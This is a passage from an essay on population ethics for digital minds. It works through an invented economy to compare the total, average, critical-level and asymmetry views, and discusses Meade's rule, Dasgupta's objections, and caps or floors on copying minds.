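- If *s* is above *e* × *z*, total welfare would rise if more people shared the income, but so large a population couldn't keep up its numbers. Subsistence is then the best outcome the economy can sustain.

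| Subsistence income | Population | Welfare of each person | Total view | Critical level of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1,250,000 | −0.22 | −278,900 | −903,900 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | −500,000 |
| 1.5 | 666,700 | 0.41 | 270,300 | −63,000 |
| 2.72 | 367,900 | 1 | 367,900 | 183,900 |
| 4.48 | 223,100 | 1.5 | 334,700 | 223,100 |
| 6 | 166,700 | 1.79 | 298,600 | 215,300 |

Overpopulation can be serious or trivial, depending on the subsistence income. The economy has 27% less welfare than it could have when that income is 1.5, but only 6% less when it is 2.

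### The same lives under other theories

A critical level of 0.5 again raises the ideal income, here to about 4.48, because a newcomer adds only ln(*y*) − 0.5 and still lowers the others' total welfare by 1 unit. At a subsistence income of 1.5, the total view's gain of 270,300 becomes a loss of 63,000.

On the average view, only ln(*y*) matters, so subsistence is the worst sustainable outcome in all three cases, even at an income of 6. Greaves points out in *Optimum population size* that, with a fixed amount to share, the best population on this view is a single person. Maskin notes in *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death* that the average view gives more sensible answers if very small populations are unproductive. Average welfare then peaks at some larger size, though still well below the size that is best on the total view.

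The procreative asymmetry agrees with the total view when subsistence is at 0.8, since all 1.25 million bad lives count against creating them. At 1.5, the newcomers' happiness counts for nothing, so the effect on existing people decides the matter. Suppose 100,000 people start with an income of 10 each and let their numbers grow until income falls to 1.5. Total welfare rises from 230,300 to 270,300, so on the total view the growth is an improvement. But the original people lose 189,700 units between them, and on the asymmetry nothing makes up for this. (If the fall in income takes centuries, the people at the end were never richer, and none of them has lost anything. Copying could bring it about in weeks.)

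Inequality sharpens the disagreement. Suppose average income is still 1.5, but half the people get 0.75 and the other half get 2.25. The better-off half have a total welfare of 270,300 and the other half have −95,900. On the total view, this is a gain of 174,400. On the asymmetry, the 95,900 units of misery count in full and the happiness doesn't offset them.

*Optimum population, welfare economics, and inequality* (Atkinson 2012) shows that inequality also reduces the ideal population on the total view when welfare is logarithmic. If half the people always get three times as much as the other half, the ideal population falls from 367,900 to about 318,600.

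### Sidgwick's and Meade's rule

Henry Sidgwick described this weighing of gains and losses in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He held that if additional people would be happy on the whole, utilitarians should compare the happiness the new people gain with the happiness everyone else loses. So the population should grow until total happiness is as large as possible, which is usually beyond the point where average happiness is highest. Quiggin (2026), in *Utilitarianism*, complains that Sidgwick asserted this without really arguing for it. The complaint also applies to the model, which only shows what follows if Sidgwick was right.

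In 1955 the economist James Meade took into account that newcomers also work. If *c* is what each person consumes and *m* is what one more person adds to output, the ideal population satisfies

- *w*(*c*) = *w*′(*c*) × (*c* − *m*)

Here *w*(*c*) is the newcomer's welfare, *c* − *m* is what she takes from the others, and *w*′(*c*) is the welfare they lose for each unit she takes. If total income is fixed, *m* is zero.

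Suppose instead that output grows with the population to the power 0.6, so doubling the population raises output by 52%. Each newcomer then produces 60% of what she consumes and lowers the others' total welfare by 0.4 units instead of 1. The ideal income per person falls from 2.72 to about 1.49, so a population with an income of 1.5 per person is no longer too large on the total view. If this population still produces 1,000,000, halving it lowers total welfare from 270,300 to 227,600. With fixed output, halving it would have raised total welfare to 366,200.

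Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, model an economy where extra people dilute natural resources but also invent things. Their calibration suggests that slightly more people would probably raise income per person in the long run. If so, and if the extra people's lives are good, the total and average views both favour some growth. Atkinson is more cautious about whether more people means more invention. He cites a review that found the evidence inconsistent, and adds that discoveries aren't independent, because inventors build on one another's work and can follow each other into dead ends. This is a particular worry for digital minds, since a million copies of one engineer would probably have fewer different ideas than a million different engineers.

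Under Meade's rule, a digital mind that lives on its wage improves the world whenever its life is worth living, even just above the zero level, provided that its arrival doesn't redistribute income among everyone else. A competitive wage equals what the mind adds to output, so *c* − *m* is zero and the rest of the economy has as much to consume as before. But the mind also lowers other workers' wages, and the money they lose goes to the owners of machines and land. If the owners are richer and gain less from each extra unit, total welfare could still fall.

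None of these models determines how many people the world should have. In one of Greaves's examples, changing a single combination of constants from 11 to 6,300 raises the ideal population from about 5,000 to about 500 trillion. Atkinson gets a more definite answer from the fixed-income model by setting the neutral income at $1.25 a day, then the international target line for extreme poverty. The ideal income per person is then $3.40 a day. World average consumption was more than seven times as high, so on his assumptions the world's population was far below the ideal.

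That conclusion depends heavily on the neutral income. The survey about living in poverty implied neutral incomes of about $16 a day for Americans and less than $1.30 for Nigerians. These would put the ideal at about $43 or below $3.60, and Atkinson's world average lies between the two. A critical level of about 2 would also raise his ideal to roughly the actual average, because it multiplies the ideal income by *e*², or 7.4. (Atkinson gives the multiplier as 1 plus the critical level, which is accurate only when the critical level is small.)

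### Dasgupta's objections

In the economist Partha Dasgupta's models of optimum population, the ideal income on the total view is only a small multiple of the neutral income. Greaves explains that the multiple depends on the shape of the welfare curve. If η (eta) measures how quickly extra income loses its value, the ideal income is η^(1/(η−1)) times the neutral income. The multiple is 2.25 when η is 1.5, 2 when η is 2, and 1.59 when η is 4. (A logarithmic welfare curve is the limiting case where η is 1.) So when η is 4, a population with a subsistence income of 1.5 times the neutral income is close to ideal.

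Maskin explains that when welfare levels off quickly, income much above the neutral level adds little to anyone's life but leaves room for far fewer people. He describes the people in such an optimum as leading good lives, "but barely". This is true of their income but less clearly of their welfare. On these curves, welfare approaches a maximum as income rises, and people at the optimum have 1 − 1/η of that maximum. With an η of 4, they have three-quarters of it, so unlimited riches would raise their welfare by only a third. Such people would be poor, but their lives need not be like those in Parfit's Z. Greaves adds that, with actual resources, the total view would favour a population like Z only on special and unrealistic assumptions.

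According to Maskin, Dasgupta replied to Parfit that once we have fixed the zero level, we should accept that life is good at any standard of living above it. This answers the charge that the poor people in the optimum have bad lives, but it does not answer the critical-level theorist's objection to adding them.

Dasgupta found that a theory that gives priority to the worse off favours a larger, poorer population, though one might expect the reverse. In a remark Atkinson quotes, he said he still found this puzzling. If we add up the square roots of people's welfare, so that a gain counts for more the worse off someone is, the ideal income in the invented economy falls from 2.72 to 1.65 and the ideal population rises to about 606,500. This happens because each new person adds the first units of welfare above zero, which count most under this theory.

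Dasgupta's deeper objection, in *Population, consumption and resources* (1997), is that the total and average views owe many of their faults to a defective concept of personhood. His later remedy is to let each generation give less weight to people it might create than to itself and its existing children. The review *Partha Dasgupta. Time and the Generations* calls this Generation-Relative Utilitarianism and says that it recommends fewer people with more consumption each. If 100,000 people already live in the invented economy and give possible people half the weight they give themselves, the best population on this view is about 244,300, with an income of about 4.1 each.

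This is a compromise between the total view and the asymmetry. If the lower weight applies to all possible people, it halves the importance of a miserable newcomer's life as well as a happy one's, a weakness the asymmetry avoids. The rankings also depend on who is already alive when someone makes the comparison. INET Oxford's *Birth and Death*, a summary of one of Dasgupta's lectures, acknowledges that bringing in personhood could make rankings intransitive.

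### If designers can change the neutral income

A designer could lower a digital mind's neutral income by giving it desires that are easy to satisfy. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* mentions a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. On a desire theory that counts such preferences, a mind could have most of what it wants before anyone spends anything on it. A hedonist would instead look for a design that lets the mind feel good while using little computing power.

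Suppose designers halve the neutral income, *z*, to 0.5 while the subsistence income stays at 1.5. Each mind's welfare rises from 0.41 to 1.10, and the total rises from 270,300 to 732,400, about twice what the best limit on numbers could have achieved with the old design. Subsistence is now more than *e* times the neutral income, so no limit on numbers would raise the total. With a critical level of 0.5, the population's value changes from −63,000 to about 399,000. The total and critical-level views now both give the population a positive value, so better design could remove their disagreement about this case without settling which view is right.

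This depends, though, on the subsistence income staying the same. Cheaper hardware could lower both the subsistence income, *s*, and the income above which a life is worth living, *z*, and competition would turn the saving into more minds. If both fall to a tenth of their original values, there are ten times as many minds, each with the same welfare as before. Starting from *s* = 0.8 and *z* = 1, the loss would grow from 278,900 to nearly 2.8 million. If only the subsistence income falls, from 1.5 to 0.8, lives that were worth living become bad.

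Designers might also change how quickly extra resources lose their value. Maskin doubts the usual reasons for assuming that extra resources lose value at all, since aversion to inequality concerns how we combine people's welfare, and attitudes to risk seem irrelevant where there is no risk. If welfare were *y* − *z*, total welfare in the invented economy would be 1,000,000 − *N*, and the best population on the total view would be one enormous mind. Shulman and Bostrom similarly argue that a few giant minds would have the most total welfare if welfare grows faster with a mind's size than the resources needed to build it, and that vast numbers of tiny minds would if welfare grows more slowly.

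### Dividing resources between humans and digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom also ask how humans should share resources with digital minds that are far better at turning resources into well-being. They compare three options: humans get everything, the digital minds get everything, or humans get 0.01% and the digital minds get the rest. On the total view, the third option is about 99.99% as good as the second. They suggest that from an ordinary human point of view, the third may also be at least 90% as good as the first, because an economy of digital minds would be so rich.

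An online reply, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the original paper never spells out the argument for the 90% figure. The argument presumably relies on extra wealth mattering less and less to people who are already rich. But Bostrom had suggested elsewhere that humans might find new and expensive ways to reach very high well-being.

How much welfare someone keeps after a large cut in income depends heavily on the welfare curve. On a logarithmic curve, cutting her income to a ten-thousandth always lowers her welfare by about 9.2 units. To keep 90% of her welfare after that cut, she would have to start with about 10⁴⁰ times the neutral income. If η is 2, welfare has an upper limit, and starting with about 100,000 times the neutral income is enough. However, the compromise doesn't depend on people keeping 90% of their welfare. On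 the logarithmic curve, someone who gets a thousand times the neutral income instead of ten million times keeps only 43% of her welfare, but she is still more than twice as well off as someone with 20 times the neutral income.

The reply also accuses Shulman and Bostrom of confusing population size with efficiency. They list fast copying among the ways digital minds could get more welfare from the same resources, but a bigger population doesn't necessarily produce more welfare per unit of resources. The objection is right. In the invented economy, a population of 666,700 gets only 0.27 units of welfare from each unit of income, compared with 0.37 for a population of 367,900.

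Shulman and Bostrom worry that if digital minds had the same right to a basic income as humans, an equal payment would eventually be too small for humans to live on. The critic answers that equal treatment needn't mean equal payments, since many countries pay extra benefits to disabled people and few consider this unfair. Suppose 10,000 humans who need 50 each share a fund of 1,000,000 with 90,000 digital minds who need 1.5 each. Equal payments of 10 would leave the humans starving, though the minds would have more than they need. If each human gets 50 instead, there is still about 5.6 for each mind. Unequal payments answer the fairness complaint well, but copying the minds could still exhaust the fund, in this case once there were more than about 333,000 of them.

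The division also depends on whether the digital minds exist yet. Shulman and Bostrom reject strict person-affecting views because of what those views imply about future generations. The critic replies that someone can reject strict person-affecting views and still believe that creating happy people is neutral. On that belief, humans have no reason to create the digital minds, but once the minds exist, their happiness counts as much as anyone's.

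### A cap, a floor or neither

Shulman and Bostrom suggest judging limits on copying by asking whether we would accept them for humans who could reproduce just as fast. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, societies would probably restrict reproduction. They might cap the population by issuing a fixed number of permits, or set a minimum standard of living for each new person by requiring parents to post a bond large enough to cover the child's needs.

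In the invented economy, a cap of 367,900 people and a floor of 2.72 units of income for each person have the same effect, until circumstances change:

- If output doubles, the cap keeps the population constant and total welfare rises to 622,900. With the floor, the population can double at the old income, for a total of 735,800.
- If output halves, income under the cap falls to 1.36 and total welfare to 112,900. The floor would stop new copies until the population had shrunk to 183,900, with a total welfare of 183,900.
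- If incomes are unequal, the cap allows some people to fall below the neutral income, while the floor protects each newcomer.

The floor therefore has advantages both on the total view and for people who mainly want to prevent bad lives. Both remedies fail in the same way if the neutral income is 3 instead of 1, because a population with 2.72 each is then slightly below the zero level. A floor that guaranteed a level of welfare instead of income would avoid this mistake, but nobody knows how to measure welfare in digital minds.

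If everyone has an equal share, the theories recommend the following:

| Theory | Subsistence at 0.8 | Subsistence at 1.5 | Subsistence at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Cap of 367,900 | Cap of 367,900 | Neither |
| Critical level of 0.5 | Cap of 223,100 | Cap of 223,100 | Neither |
| Average view | Lowest possible cap | Lowest possible cap | Lowest possible cap |
| Asymmetry | Floor of 1 | Neither, unless existing minds would lose | Neither, unless existing minds would lose |

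Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can outweigh a single terrible life would need either a floor with no exceptions or no new minds.

With neither a cap nor a floor, it matters how the population stops growing at subsistence. Greaves argues that, on any plausible axiology, it is better to reach the same population through fewer births than through more deaths, because famine and war involve so much suffering. For digital minds, the corresponding choice is between not starting a copy and deleting one that can't pay its costs. The difference is small if deletion is painless and the mind doesn't object, but large for minds like Armstrong's unhappy uploads.

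A limit may not last if the majority come to oppose it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that have good lives and want to preserve the arrangement. They also ask whether it is wrong to design minds so precisely that they are sure to consent, since many people would object to parents doing this to their children through genetic engineering. On the total view, when subsistence is at 0.8, the limited population's total is about 647,000 units higher than the unlimited one's, so that objection would have to be weighty to justify giving up the limit.

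If nobody can enforce a limit, the ideal population is irrelevant, and the designer can only choose between a population at subsistence and none. On the total view, she should start the first minds if the subsistence income will be 1.5, but not if it will be 0.8. With a critical level of 0.5, she should not start them in either case.
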